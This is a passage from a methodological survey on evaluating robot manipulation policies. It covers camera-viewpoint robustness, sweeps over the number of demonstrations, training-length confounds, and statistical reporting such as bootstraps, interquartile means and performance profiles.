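The network can infer $T_{TC}$, the camera's position relative to the table, from the table's edges and corners. If the robot always stands in the same place, $T_{RT}$, the table's position relative to the robot, never changes, so the network can memorise it. If somebody then moves the robot 10 cm along the table, the policy's estimate of every object's position is 10 cm off.

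If a benchmark varies the cameras but keeps a single scene, a policy that locates the camera from the table's edges can score as well as one that locates it from the robot itself. The difference appears only after someone reinstalls the robot.

To expose the shortcut, Jiang and colleagues built two versions of six simulated tasks. The fixed version always arranges the robot, table and floor the same way, while the randomised version changes the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor each time. ACT did worse in the randomised version of every task. More varied scenes are also harder to learn from, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the policies had used the background. Better evidence is that information about the camera's position helped most in the randomised scenes, where the background no longer provides it.

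Jiang and colleagues gave the policies six numbers per pixel describing the pixel's line of sight in the robot's coordinates. This raised the average success rate over the six tasks from 25% to 35% for ACT, from 17% to 28% for Diffusion Policy and from 31% to 43% for SmolVLA.

Nakura and colleagues found no such gain when they reused two of these tasks. A policy with line-of-sight inputs scored 68.0% on the can task and 22.7% on Square, compared with 68.7% and 24.0% for a similar policy without them. One possible reason is that they gave their policies the robot's own state, which Jiang and colleagues left out. A policy given its gripper's position can compare that with where the gripper appears in the image, and so infer the camera's position. The two studies differ in other ways too. Diffusion Policy scored 23.1% on the can task in one study and 1.3% in the other, even though the study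 with the lower score used the more generous best-checkpoint rule.

Randomising the scene can be impractical with a physical robot. Jiang and colleagues' robot arm was too heavy to move, so they covered the background with green cloth.

### Cameras the policy has never seen

In *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) filmed simulated demonstrations from 25 positions, up to 90° to either side of the usual camera and 15° above or below it. They trained Diffusion Policy on 10 of these views, held out the other 15, and ran 20 rollouts per view. They also report scores from eight cameras outside this range for four of the five tasks, and say that every method failed the fifth, making coffee, from those cameras. The table gives percentage success rates for an ordinary pretrained encoder and for VILA, their own encoder, which focuses on how the scene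 changes between images.

| Task | Ordinary: training / held-out / outside | VILA: training / held-out / outside |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 97 / 77 / 28 | 100 / 95 / 93 |
| Square | 57 / 9 / <1 | 69 / 20 / 3 |
| Stacking three blocks | 64 / 24 / 6 | 69 / 54 / 35 |
| Making coffee | 63 / <1 / 0 | 63 / 13 / 0 |
| Putting a mug away | 56 / 10 / 3 | 57 / 28 / 12 |

The two encoders do equally well from the training views of the coffee task, but the ordinary one almost never succeeds from the held-out views. Those views lie within the range of the training cameras, so ten cameras spread over 180° were too few for the ordinary encoder to handle the views between them. Jeong and colleagues also tested a policy with Jiang and colleagues' camera information. It succeeded in 46% of cube lifts from held-out views, against 77% for the ordinary encoder, so whether that information helps evidently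 depends on the rest of the method.

LIBERO-Plus is the most common test with unseen cameras. It contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, of which 1,599 change the camera's position, direction or field of view (*DIVA*, 2026). Under the official protocol, policies train only on standard LIBERO demonstrations and attempt each variant once. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, attributes failures under camera changes to errors in locating things.

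The six released models that Wang and colleagues ran were nearly tied on standard LIBERO, but their success rates under the camera changes ranged from 40% to 73%, averaging 58%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the highest standard score, had the lowest score under the camera changes.

A pooled LIBERO-Plus score can hide this weakness, because camera variants make up only 16% of the total. A policy that failed all of them and succeeded everywhere else would still score 84%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the best pooled score in its comparison, 87.8%, but its policy succeeded in only 60.9% of the camera variants, 14.9 points behind the best competitor.

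A single camera score also combines results from small and large shifts. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests three severities separately, and the success rate of one model, GR00T-N1.7, fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further. Two benchmarks of "camera robustness" could rank the same policies differently just because one moves the camera further.

### Wrist cameras

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view doesn't depend on where the outside camera is. On the moving-camera version of Square, Lee and colleagues found that adding a wrist camera raised the success rate from 21% to 66% without CLASS and from 68% to 90% with CLASS. This narrowed the gap between the two policies from 47 points to 24. Wrist images also help when the outside camera is fixed. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed them from robomimic policies, success fell by 9% on one task and by 43% on another.

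A camera test that keeps the wrist view partly measures how well a policy can manage without the outside camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats the wrist view as a shortcut and masks it during training and testing. It warns that its scores can't be compared with standard LIBERO-Plus results, which include the wrist view. Jiang and colleagues left the wrist camera out for a similar reason.

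Whether to include the wrist camera depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether a robot will keep working after someone bumps the camera tripod should use every camera the robot normally uses. To test whether an encoder copes with new viewpoints, the policy should be both trained and tested without the wrist camera, since a policy that has learned to rely on wrist images may fail without them for reasons unrelated to viewpoint.

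### Choosing the views and reporting them

Evaluators should fix the test cameras before training and publish their positions. Choosing the best view after testing inflates the score, just as choosing the best checkpoint does. If a policy's true success rate is 50% from each of three cameras and each camera gets one 50-rollout test, the highest of the three scores averages about 56%.

Some random camera positions make a task impossible, for example when the robot blocks the view. A rule that excludes them is fair if it applies to every method and before any rollout. Nakura and colleagues redrew a camera position if the door handle was out of sight at the start. For LIBERO, Lee and colleagues (PAIR, 2026) drew 50 camera positions per task in advance and required the gripper to stay in view. The results then apply only to camera positions that meet the rule.

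An evaluation also needs to define an "unseen" viewpoint. In their real-robot tests, Lee and colleagues redrew a camera position if both the camera and the point it faced were within 1 cm of a training view. This rule prevents exact repeats but still allows a camera 2 cm from a training position, which is a mild test. Reporting each test view's distance to the nearest training camera is more informative. Jeong and colleagues sorted their 15 held-out views into four groups by this distance and plotted success for each group, which shows how quickly a policy deteriorates as the distance grows.

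A drop in success is hard to interpret without the starting success rate. In *RayViT* (2026), the method with the smallest drop under camera changes, 0.4 points, had low success rates to begin with. The share of success retained is also hard to interpret alone. On the mug task, Jeong and colleagues' version of CLASS kept 29% of its training-view success on held-out views, compared with 17% for the ordinary encoder. But the ordinary encoder succeeded more often on those views, in 9.7% of rollouts against 6.4%. Papers should therefore report success rates for both the training views and the changed views.

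The spread between views and the spread between seeds answer different questions, so they need separate figures. Suppose a recipe averages 70%, 55% and 40% at three cameras, with matched views and three seeds at each, and the seeds at any one camera have a standard deviation of 8 points. The overall mean is 55%, and its standard error depends on the claim:

- For these three cameras, only the seeds matter, and the standard error is $8/\sqrt{9} = 2.7$ points.
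- For cameras in general, the three camera averages are the sample. Their standard deviation is 15 points, so the standard error is $15/\sqrt{3} = 8.7$, and the 95% t interval is about ±37 points.

Pooling all nine scores gives a standard error of 4.9 points, which is wrong for both claims. Three cameras are too few to support a claim about cameras in general, however many seeds the evaluator trains. With multiple or unseen views, each trained policy is tested on every camera. The evaluator should therefore average over the cameras within each seed before computing the spread over seeds, as with several tasks, and report the results by view in a separate table.

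The designs also differ in how many training runs they need. With five views, three seeds and 50 rollouts for each combination, every design takes 750 rollouts, but matched views need 15 training runs while the other two designs need three. An unseen-view test should include the training views as a baseline, which doubles the total to 1,500 rollouts if there are five of each. At 50 seconds per rollout, as in Cowling's setup, those would take about 21 hours on a physical robot, not counting the time to move the cameras.

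Giving every rollout its own camera position saves rollouts, and Lee and colleagues did this in their real-robot tests of PAIR, with 30 rollouts per task and method. For the same number of rollouts, it estimates the average success rate over camera positions more precisely than repeating a few positions would, just as fresh starting states do. The evaluator can't report results for single views, but can still group the rollouts by distance from the nearest training camera. Results for single views are noisy unless each view gets many rollouts. With 20 rollouts per view, as in Jeong and colleagues' study, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points at one view and under 6 points for a group of four.

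## How should a sweep over the number of demonstrations be run?

The size of the dataset can change which policy looks best, just as the camera position can, so a comparison at a single size can be misleading. On Cowling's SO-101 arm, a fine-tuned π0.5 (four billion weights) succeeded in 16 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 demonstrations, while ACT, trained from scratch apart from its image encoder, succeeded in 1. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 and π0.5 in 30.

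### Where ACT catches up with π0.5

The table gives successes out of total rollouts at each number of demonstrations for the four recipes that worked, with 95% Wilson intervals in per cent. The Diffusion Policy row comes from the trimmed demonstrations.

| Recipe | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Odds ratio when the data double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 (0–13) | 11/40 (16–43) | 18/40 (31–60) | 37/40 (80–97) | 35/40 (74–95) | 3.89 (2.70–5.62) |
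| π0.5 | 16/40 (26–55) | 28/40 (55–82) | 27/40 (52–80) | 30/40 (60–86) | 29/40 (57–84) | 1.37 (1.15–1.63) |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 (1–17) | 4/40 (4–23) | 21/40 (37–67) | 14/40 (22–50) | 15/40 (24–53) | 1.61 (1.21–2.14) |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 (0–16) | 6/20 (15–52) | 25/50 (37–63) | 6/30 (10–37) | 12/30 (25–58) | 1.32 (0.88–1.97) |

SmolVLA's dip after 50 demonstrations reflects how often the arm failed to start, and Diffusion Policy's dip at 100 comes mostly from one training seed.

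The last column comes from a logistic regression. It assumes that the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, follow a power of the number of demonstrations $d$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,d^{\beta}$$

Each doubling of the data then multiplies the odds of success by $2^\beta$, the odds ratio. With ACT's ratio of 3.89, a policy that succeeds half the time would succeed 80% of the time after one doubling. With π0.5's ratio of 1.37, it would reach 58%. A single ratio is a crude summary of either curve, though, because π0.5's odds rose 3.5-fold between 12 and 25 demonstrations and hardly changed afterwards, while ACT's rose about 15-fold between 50 and 100 and then fell slightly.

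The intervals for the two odds ratios don't overlap, so π0.5's lead clearly shrinks as the data grow. Whether ACT overtakes it is less certain. Fisher's exact test gives a p value of 7% for the gap at 100 demonstrations and 16% at 200. If the true rates at 100 were the observed 92.5% and 75%, an 80% chance of detecting the gap would take about 69 rollouts per recipe, even with no variation between training runs. Treating each policy as one observation, with four for ACT and three for π0.5, gives a 95% interval for ACT's lead of about −7 to +38 points. Cowling also tested π0.5 in dimmer light than ACT, which may have lowered its success rate.

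The number of demonstrations a method needs, which researchers often use to summarise a sweep, depends on the target success rate. By interpolating the log odds of success between neighbouring demonstration counts, we estimate that π0.5 needed about 15 demonstrations to succeed half the time and ACT about 53. ACT needed about 75 to reach 80% success, and π0.5 never reached it.

In the recordings, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations closed its gripper away from the ball in 47 of 60 rollouts, but with 100 or more it almost always reached the ball. π0.5 had the ball between its fingers in 37 or 38 of 40 rollouts at every size from 25 upwards, but carried it in only 28 to 31. Its remaining failures were in grasping, and more demonstrations did not reduce them.

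### Choosing the sizes

Cowling's demonstration counts roughly double at each step, which suits curves that change with each doubling of the data. Five evenly spaced counts over the same range would be 12, 59, 106, 153 and 200. Three of those fall where the curves of both leading policies had flattened out, and only one falls where π0.5 was far ahead.

The smallest number of demonstrations has to be low enough to leave room for improvement. Xu and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy on random subsets of 75, 150 and 225 demonstrations and on all 300. On Square, the success rates were 62.5%, 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.7%. On the can-moving task, they were 94.7%, 97.0%, 97.5% and 96.7%, so a sweep over these sizes could not have shown that another method needs less data.

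A demonstration count also needs to specify whether it is per task or for the whole benchmark suite. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026), which studies vision-language-action models, counts demonstrations for a whole LIBERO suite, so its smallest set of five leaves at least half of the suite's ten tasks without any. *ScaleVLA* (2026) counts them per task, so five demonstrations there means 50 for the suite.

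Demonstrations also differ in length. In the mixed-skill Square data, the 75 shortest demonstrations average 159 time steps, while 75 that Xu and colleagues picked with a diversity measure average 403. The first set therefore has about 12,000 frames and the second about 30,000, so papers should report the number of frames as well as the number of demonstrations.

### Nested subsets and repeated draws

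Before training anything, Cowling used a recorded random seed to arrange 200 demonstrations into nested subsets, so that the subset of 12 is contained in the subset of 25, the 25 in the 50, and so on. Going from 50 to 100 therefore adds 50 demonstrations without replacing the first 50. Because both policies train on those first 50, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between them is less noisy than it would be with separate subsets.

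Every recipe should be trained on the same subsets of demonstrations, for the same reason that two policies should be evaluated from the same initial states. An unusually good set of 25 demonstrations then helps all the recipes, though not necessarily equally.

When the subsets are nested, an unrepresentative first dozen demonstrations also makes up nearly half of the 25-demonstration subset and a quarter of the 50-demonstration subset, so one unlucky draw can shift the whole low-demonstration end of the curve. More training seeds don't help, because every seed uses the same demonstrations. The effect is visible only if the subsets are drawn again.

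Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the random draw at one size, drawing 75 of the 300 Square demonstrations three times and training three policies on each set. The mean success rates were 62.5%, 60.7% and 59.8%. Their standard deviation is 1.4 points, less than the 2 points expected from chance variation in rollout outcomes alone with 600 rollouts per set, so the draw had no visible effect. But there were only three sets, and the training seeds differed between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the draw. Selecting demonstrations non-randomly had a much larger effect. Policies trained on 75 demonstrations chosen by the diversity measure, 51 of them from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled, scored 41.7%.

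Let $\sigma_D^2$ be the variance in true success between draws of demonstrations and $\sigma^2$ the variance between training runs on the same draw. With $M$ draws, $S$ training runs on each and $n$ rollouts per policy, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MS} + \frac{p(1-p)}{MSn}$$

Suppose $\sigma_D$ is 6 points, $\sigma$ is 8 points, $p$ is 60% and each policy gets 50 rollouts. Three training runs on one draw of demonstrations give a standard error of 8.6 points, while using a new draw for each run gives 7.0. The second plan needs no more training or testing, so a claim about what 50 demonstrations can achieve should rest on a new draw for every run. However, this plan can't separate the variance between draws from the variance between training runs, which takes at least two runs per draw.

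An evaluator can combine nested subsets with repeated draws by shuffling the whole pool several times and taking the first 12, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations from each order. The pool has to be much larger than the largest subset, or the draws will overlap heavily. Two random sets of 100 from a pool of 200 share 50 demonstrations on average, and the only set of 200 is the pool itself. The spread between draws therefore shrinks towards zero as the subsets approach the size of the pool, even if a newly recorded set of 200 would give quite different results.

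### Why more data can mean less training

Cowling trained each recipe for the same number of steps at every dataset size. The number of times the policy sees each frame is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{\text{training steps} \times \text{batch size}}{\text{frames in the training set}}$$

ACT trains for 100,000 steps on 8 frames each, or 800,000 samples in total. That is about 130 passes over the 12-demonstration set (about 6,200 frames) and 7.8 passes over the 200-demonstration set (102,792 frames). Each doubling of the data halves the training on each frame, so a single curve can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of less training on each frame.

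| Recipe | Passes, 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 130 | 62 | 31 | 16 | 7.8 |
| π0.5 | 31 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| SmolVLA | 208 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1,256 | 603 | 302 | 151 | 75 |

If success stops rising at high demonstration counts, more data may have stopped helping, or training may be too short to use it. For ACT, Cowling leaves open whether success has a ceiling near 90% or the policies were mildly undertrained, but ACT's held-out error levelled off early in the follow-up study of validation loss, which suggests a ceiling. It is less clear whether π0.5 reached a ceiling. With 200 demonstrations it saw each frame only about twice in its 6,000 training steps, while published configurations use 20,000 to 30,000 steps or more. Cowling chose 6,000 mainly to save time, based on a pilot of a different fine-tuning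 recipe, and didn't revisit the choice.

π0.5's plateau may also come from the weights that stayed fixed. Cowling froze the vision-language part of the model and trained only the part that generates actions. Chand and Villa Floran tried both versions in simulation with the full LIBERO training sets. Freezing lowered π0.5 from 97% to 74% on the Spatial suite, where the layout of objects varies, and from 98% to 47% on the suite of long tasks. Simulated results needn't carry over to an SO-101, but they make it plausible that a fully trained π0.5 would have stayed ahead of ACT, or at least level with it.

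Cowling therefore keeps only the conclusions that don't depend on the right-hand end of the curves. Below 50 demonstrations, π0.5 far outperforms the policies trained from scratch. Too little training can't explain ACT's failures there, because the small datasets got the most passes. ACT needs between 50 and 100 demonstrations to learn the task under its default recipe. Cowling drops the claims that more data stopped helping π0.5 after 25 demonstrations and ACT after 100. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations applies only to these two recipes.

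### Fixed steps, fixed passes or convergence

| Design | What stays the same | Main risk | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Number of weight updates | Large datasets get too little training | Success for a given amount of computing |
| Fixed passes | Times the policy sees each frame | Small datasets get too few updates | Success when computing grows with the data |
| Training to convergence | The rule for stopping | The rule may stop some sizes too early, and costs differ | What the demonstrations can teach |

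Training for a fixed number of passes over the data removes Cowling's confound but introduces another, because at the same batch size smaller datasets get fewer gradient updates. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned five pretrained models on nested subsets for 6 to 8 passes at each size, and tested each checkpoint in 400 rollouts. With all 432 demonstrations of the Spatial suite, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 both reached 97.2%. With 50 demonstrations, π0.5 scored 94.2% and GR00T N1.6 scored 30.8%. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run. With about 12 checkpoints tested per run, picking the best one adds at most about 4 points by luck.

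N1.6 appears to need more demonstrations than π0.5, but part of the difference could be that it learns more slowly. π0.5's full-data run took 1,600 steps for about 1.5 passes, so one pass over 50 demonstrations takes roughly 120 steps, and the whole 50-demonstration run takes fewer than 1,000. On the full dataset, N1.6 needed 2,600 steps to reach 70% success, while π0.5 needed 200. N1.6 might have done much better with more steps on the same 50 demonstrations. A run on five demonstrations gets fewer than 100 steps, which may be too few for any model that doesn't learn very quickly.

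Chand and Villa Floran summarise the curves with a multiplier. They take one model's score at size $B$, find the smallest tested size $B'$ at which another model matches it, and report $B/B'$. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 with 25 demonstrations (75.0%) beat its predecessor π0 with 50 (63.0%), so the multiplier is 2. Across the suites, π0.5 needed between a half and a fifth of π0's demonstrations. The multiplier is easy to read, but it changes in jumps because only some sizes are tested. On the suite where the goal varies, GR00T N1.5 scored 51.2% with 50 demonstrations and π0.5 scored 50.0% with 25. The 1.2-point gap is half the standard error of a single score, yet it makes the multiplier 1 instead of 2.

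A sweep with a fixed number of epochs can also produce a jagged curve. *DynamicManip* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for catching and hitting moving objects for 300 epochs at each of four dataset sizes. With 1, 10, 50 and 200 demonstrations, the success rates were 27%, 15%, 19% and 55% for tapping a moving target, and 8%, 54%, 37% and 50% for catching an object. More demonstrations of the same kind should rarely make a policy worse, so the dips probably come from which demonstrations were drawn or from variation between training runs. The results don't include the spread between runs, so they can't confirm this.

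*DynamicManip* also shows that the number of demonstrations may not reveal how the data were produced. A program turned one recorded demonstration into 200 synthetic ones, and policies trained on these did about as well as policies trained on 200 separate demonstrations in four of the five simulated tasks, and better in the fifth. In human effort, the synthetic set counts as one demonstration. But because training ran for 300 epochs at each dataset size, the 200 synthetic episodes also led to about 200 times as many weight updates as the single original, so some of the gain may come from the extra updates rather than the added variety.

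*ScaleVLA* trains for 5,000 steps regardless of the number of demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task on the goal suite, enlarging the pretrained model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised the success rate from 39.4% to 77.4%. The gap between model sizes generally narrowed as demonstrations were added, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how many demonstrations are used.

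*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) increases the number of training updates along with the number of demonstrations, and attributes its gains to data and computing together. It compares plain BC with a version that also receives a quality label for each demonstration. For X-VLA, one of the three models, the labels helped with 1,000 and 5,000 demonstrations but not with 2,500. Because the lead reversed twice, the differences are more likely to be noise than an effect of dataset size.

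Training to convergence shows the effect of the number of demonstrations most clearly, but it can take a long time. Giving ACT 130 passes over Cowling's 200 demonstrations would take about 1.7 million steps, or 77 hours per run instead of 4.6. Few policies need that many passes, though. The evaluator can use pilot runs on the largest and smallest datasets to fix a training length for each size before starting the main runs.

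A check that takes less compute is to keep the fixed-step design and retrain only the policy for the largest dataset, for twice as many steps. If its success rate doesn't rise, undertraining is unlikely to explain the plateau. If it does, the larger datasets need longer training runs.

Settings other than length can also favour small or large datasets. Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and got 4 successes in 110 rollouts with no trend across dataset sizes. At 100 demonstrations, a tenfold higher learning rate raised one adapter policy's score from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10, and training the whole action-generating part of the model scored 9 of 10. A sweep with only the first recipe would have suggested that π0.5 can't learn the task from any number of demonstrations. Tuning only at 100 demonstrations may still favour that size, so it is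 fairest to give every method the same tuning budget at both a small and a large size.

### Pretraining and dataset size in earlier studies

In their 2022 sweep, Nair and colleagues also trained for the same number of steps at every dataset size. The R3M encoder beat the other encoders and training from scratch at all sizes in all three simulators, and they concluded that its advantage doesn't depend on dataset size. But the sweep stopped at 25 demonstrations or fewer for most tasks, so it would not have shown another method overtaking R3M at larger sizes.

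In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared three frozen pretrained encoders, including R3M, with a small network trained from scratch. They used 10, 25 and 100 demonstrations, with three seeds, and measured reward rather than success rate on five simulated control tasks. The frozen encoders were slightly ahead at 10 demonstrations, but the network trained from scratch was ahead at 100. Every method got much worse with fewer demonstrations, so Hansen and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck with little data is learning to act rather than learning to see.

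In Hansen and colleagues' Adroit experiments with 100 demonstrations, the measured advantage of pretraining depended heavily on the baseline. The network trained from scratch succeeded in 19.4% of rollouts, and in 63.1% when the training images were shifted at random by a few pixels. Frozen R3M scored 64.0%, so a sweep against the weaker baseline would have shown a 45-point advantage for pretraining, while the stronger baseline shows almost none. R3M scored 80.5% when it was fine-tuned on the demonstrations, also with shifted images. Frozen pretrained features may therefore lose their lead as data accumulates, while fine-tuned ones keep it. The frozen part of Cowling's π0.5 could lose its lead in the same way.

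The 2021 sweep by Mandlekar and colleagues contains no pretrained policies, but it shows how strongly the slope depends on the task. They trained BC-RNN on 20%, 50% and 100% of the 200 demonstrations from a skilled operator. With state input, the best-checkpoint success rates in per cent were:

| Task | 40 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| Square | 39 | 67 | 84 |
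| Transport | 7 | 44 | 71 |

On Square, the odds of success grew about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the number of demonstrations over the whole range, as the logistic model assumes. The sweep also has Cowling's confound. An epoch in robomimic is a fixed number of steps, so policies trained on 40 demonstrations saw each frame five times as often as policies trained on 200.

### Which demonstrations to add

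Doubling a dataset can make a policy worse if the new demonstrations are of lower quality. Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations of the Square task from unskilled operators to 100 from skilled ones. BC-RNN's success rate rose from 66% to 73%, but plain BC's fell from 59% to 47%. Drawing subsets at random from a mixed pool keeps the mix of operators roughly constant across sizes. If a sweep starts with the best operator and adds the others later, quality changes along with quantity, and their effects can't be separated.

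The variety of scenes matters in the same way. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected $K$ demonstrations with each of $N$ objects in each of $M$ environments, for a total of $M \times N \times K$. They found that success in new environments and with new objects follows roughly a power law in the number of training environments and objects, and that this variety matters more than the number of demonstrations in each. Recording several objects per environment helped when there were few environments, but the benefit was negligible with 16. They recommend using as many environments as possible, with one new object in each, and found that 32 such pairs were generally enough for a policy to work in new environments with new objects.

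Most of the sweeps above add demonstrations of the same task in the same scene, so they vary only $K$. Cowling's 200 demonstrations show one table, and the ten test placements lie within the area they cover, so ACT's plateau near 90% applies to that table. Measuring how many demonstrations a policy needs to work in other rooms requires varying the number of rooms in the sweep and testing in rooms that none of the demonstrations show.

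## How should seeds, viewpoints and demonstration counts be combined and reported?

A study that varies seeds, cameras and demonstration counts produces dozens of scores, and most papers combine them into one. Nair and colleagues, for example, average 27 training runs into one score per task. That average estimates how well an encoder would do if one of the nine combinations of camera view and demonstration count were picked at random and the policy were trained once. A laboratory has one camera setup and one dataset, so it needs the score for the combination closest to its own.

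### What an average over the grid hides

Suppose two methods have these success rates, each averaged over seeds and views:

| Demonstrations | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 42% |
| 25 | 60% | 43% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

B is the better choice with 5 demonstrations and A with 25, where A is still improving. The tie also depends on which demonstration counts are tested. Without the 5-demonstration runs, A would lead by 50% to 42.5%. Without the 25-demonstration runs, B would lead by 38.5% to 30%. Neither set of counts would be wrong, so the choice between them partly determines which policy wins.

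An average over views can hide a reversal in the same way, as it does for CLIP and MoCo. If one method leads in every cell, the average is a fair summary and omits only how much the lead varies. Nine cell scores per method fit in a small table, so a paper can print them next to the average.

### Why 27 runs are not 27 repeats

The standard deviation over all runs in a grid includes differences caused by the camera and the amount of data, as well as chance. Suppose the camera makes no difference in the example above and each run's score scatters by 10 points around its cell's average. The standard deviation over all 27 runs is then about 19 points for A and 11 for B. A looks much less reliable, but its scores vary more only because it gains more from extra demonstrations.

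The standard errors for R3M may mix variation from retraining with differences between tasks, views and dataset sizes. On Franka Kitchen, Nair and colleagues report 53.1% with a standard error of 2.7 points. If they calculated that error by treating all 135 runs (five tasks with 27 runs each) as repeats, the runs have a standard deviation of 31 points. Retraining rarely causes so much spread, so most of it would come from the other differences.

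To measure chance alone, the evaluator compares each score $y_{c,s}$ with the mean $\bar y_c$ of its own cell. With nine cells and three seeds,

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{9}\sum_{s=1}^{3}(y_{c,s}-\bar y_c)^2$$

and the standard error of the grid average is $s/\sqrt{27}$. If $s$ is 10 points, that is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval is about ±4. Pooling the spread also helps with single cells. Three runs on their own typically give ±25 points, but with $s$ estimated from all nine cells the interval is ±12. This works only if the cells have a similar spread, which fails when some success rates are close to 0 or 100%.

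The runs may also share demonstrations. For Franka Kitchen and Adroit, Nair and colleagues replayed an expert program's movements and rendered them as images. If the three views show the same movements, one unlucky set of five demonstrations lowers nine scores at once, and the formula above doesn't account for this.

### A bootstrap that follows the design

The bootstrap can handle unequal spreads and does not need a formula for the standard error. For a comparison of two methods over a grid, it works like this:

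1. In each cell, draw as many training runs as the cell contains, with replacement. Three runs might give run 2 twice and run 3 once.
2. For each drawn run, draw as many of its rollout outcomes as it has, again with replacement. A run drawn twice gets two separate sets of outcomes.
3. Average the outcomes within runs, the runs within cells, and the cells with the same weights as in the published score. Subtract one method's average from the other's.
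4. Repeat all this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The evaluator never resamples the cells, because the views and sizes were chosen, not drawn at random.

Cowling's results for ACT and SmolVLA cover four policies at each of five dataset sizes, with ten rollouts per policy. ACT averages 51% over the five sizes and SmolVLA 28%. The interval for the 23-point lead runs from about 12 to 34 points. Skipping step 1 and resampling only rollouts would give about 15 to 31 points, which is too narrow because it leaves out the differences between policies.

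Leaving a level out of the resampling can do much more damage. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated a benchmark for AI agents that operate phone apps. Each app has several tasks, each task appears in several configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. Intervals from resampling only the attempts contained the true score in 17% of simulations. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to 95%.

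With three runs per cell, the nested bootstrap is only approximate. The variance of three scores around their own mean is on average two thirds of the true variance, so resampling runs (step 1) makes the interval too narrow. Resampling rollouts (step 2) widens it, because the run scores already include rollout noise and step 2 adds it again. With a seed standard deviation of 8 points and 50 rollouts per run, the two errors almost cancel. With ten runs per cell, step 2 makes the interval about 15% too wide and is better left out. Sangwan and Zhang had ten policies per condition and resampled only the policies. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents with three seeds, calls the coverage of its nested intervals approximate and gives more weight to the gain having the same sign in all nine pairings of seed and environment.

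In step 2, if every policy starts from the same list of states, the evaluator instead draws one list of states per repetition and uses it for every run and both methods. *CriticHack* (2026), which compares reward models for training robot policies, resamples five training runs separately for each reward but uses the same resample of its 512 evaluation seeds for every reward.

Whether to resample tasks depends on the claim. D'Oro and colleagues never resample their 15 apps, because they picked the apps themselves and want the score for only those apps. If the claim extends to other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator does need to resample, first drawing whole tasks, each with all its cells, runs and rollouts for both methods. *ChunkTrust* (2026), which adjusts how many planned actions a robot executes before it plans again, did this with the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. It found an average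 gain of 6.8 points, with an interval of 3.75 to 9.95, although results got worse on nine tasks.

Resampling tasks doesn't work when there are very few of them. R3M's Adroit suite has only two, so half of all draws would contain the same task twice. If one policy learns all the tasks, runs are resampled before tasks, and each drawn run keeps its scores on every task, because a poor run may do badly on many of them.

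### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

An average across tasks can depend heavily on a few of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al.) describes this problem in Atari games, where a program can score 50 times as much as a person on one game and less than a person on another. The paper recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For 12 tasks with three runs each, that means dropping the 9 lowest and 9 highest scores and averaging the middle 18.

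Success rates can't exceed 100%, so one task can't dominate an average the way one Atari game can, and trimming has drawbacks. Suppose a new method raises the three hardest of 12 tasks from 0 to 20%, while all other scores stay above 20%. The mean rises by 5 points, but the interquartile mean doesn't change, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, which all come from those three tasks. It can also hide occasional failed training runs. If one run in five fails, as happened when Choi and colleagues retrained their language model, the interquartile mean of 20 runs on one task leaves out all four failures, which matter to anyone who can train only once.

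A performance profile keeps all the scores. For each threshold $\tau$ it gives the share of runs that score above it:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, for $M$ tasks and $N$ runs, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The area under the curve is the mean, and the curve crosses one half at the median. In the example of methods A and B, ignoring noise, a third of A's runs exceed 50% and none of B's do, while all of B's exceed 30% and only two thirds of A's do. The profile shows this difference, which the average hides, but it doesn't show that A's high scores come from the larger dataset, so it is better to draw one profile per dataset size. It is also better to compute the interquartile mean separately for each size, because in a mixed list it mostly drops the runs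 with the least and the most data.

Neither tool makes up for a lack of runs. On a single task with three runs, the profile has only three steps, and trimming a quarter of the scores removes nothing because a quarter of three is less than one. Agarwal and colleagues tested their bootstrap, which resamples runs within each task, by drawing small sets from 200 runs on each of 26 games. Its intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three.

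### Spending a fixed number of rollouts

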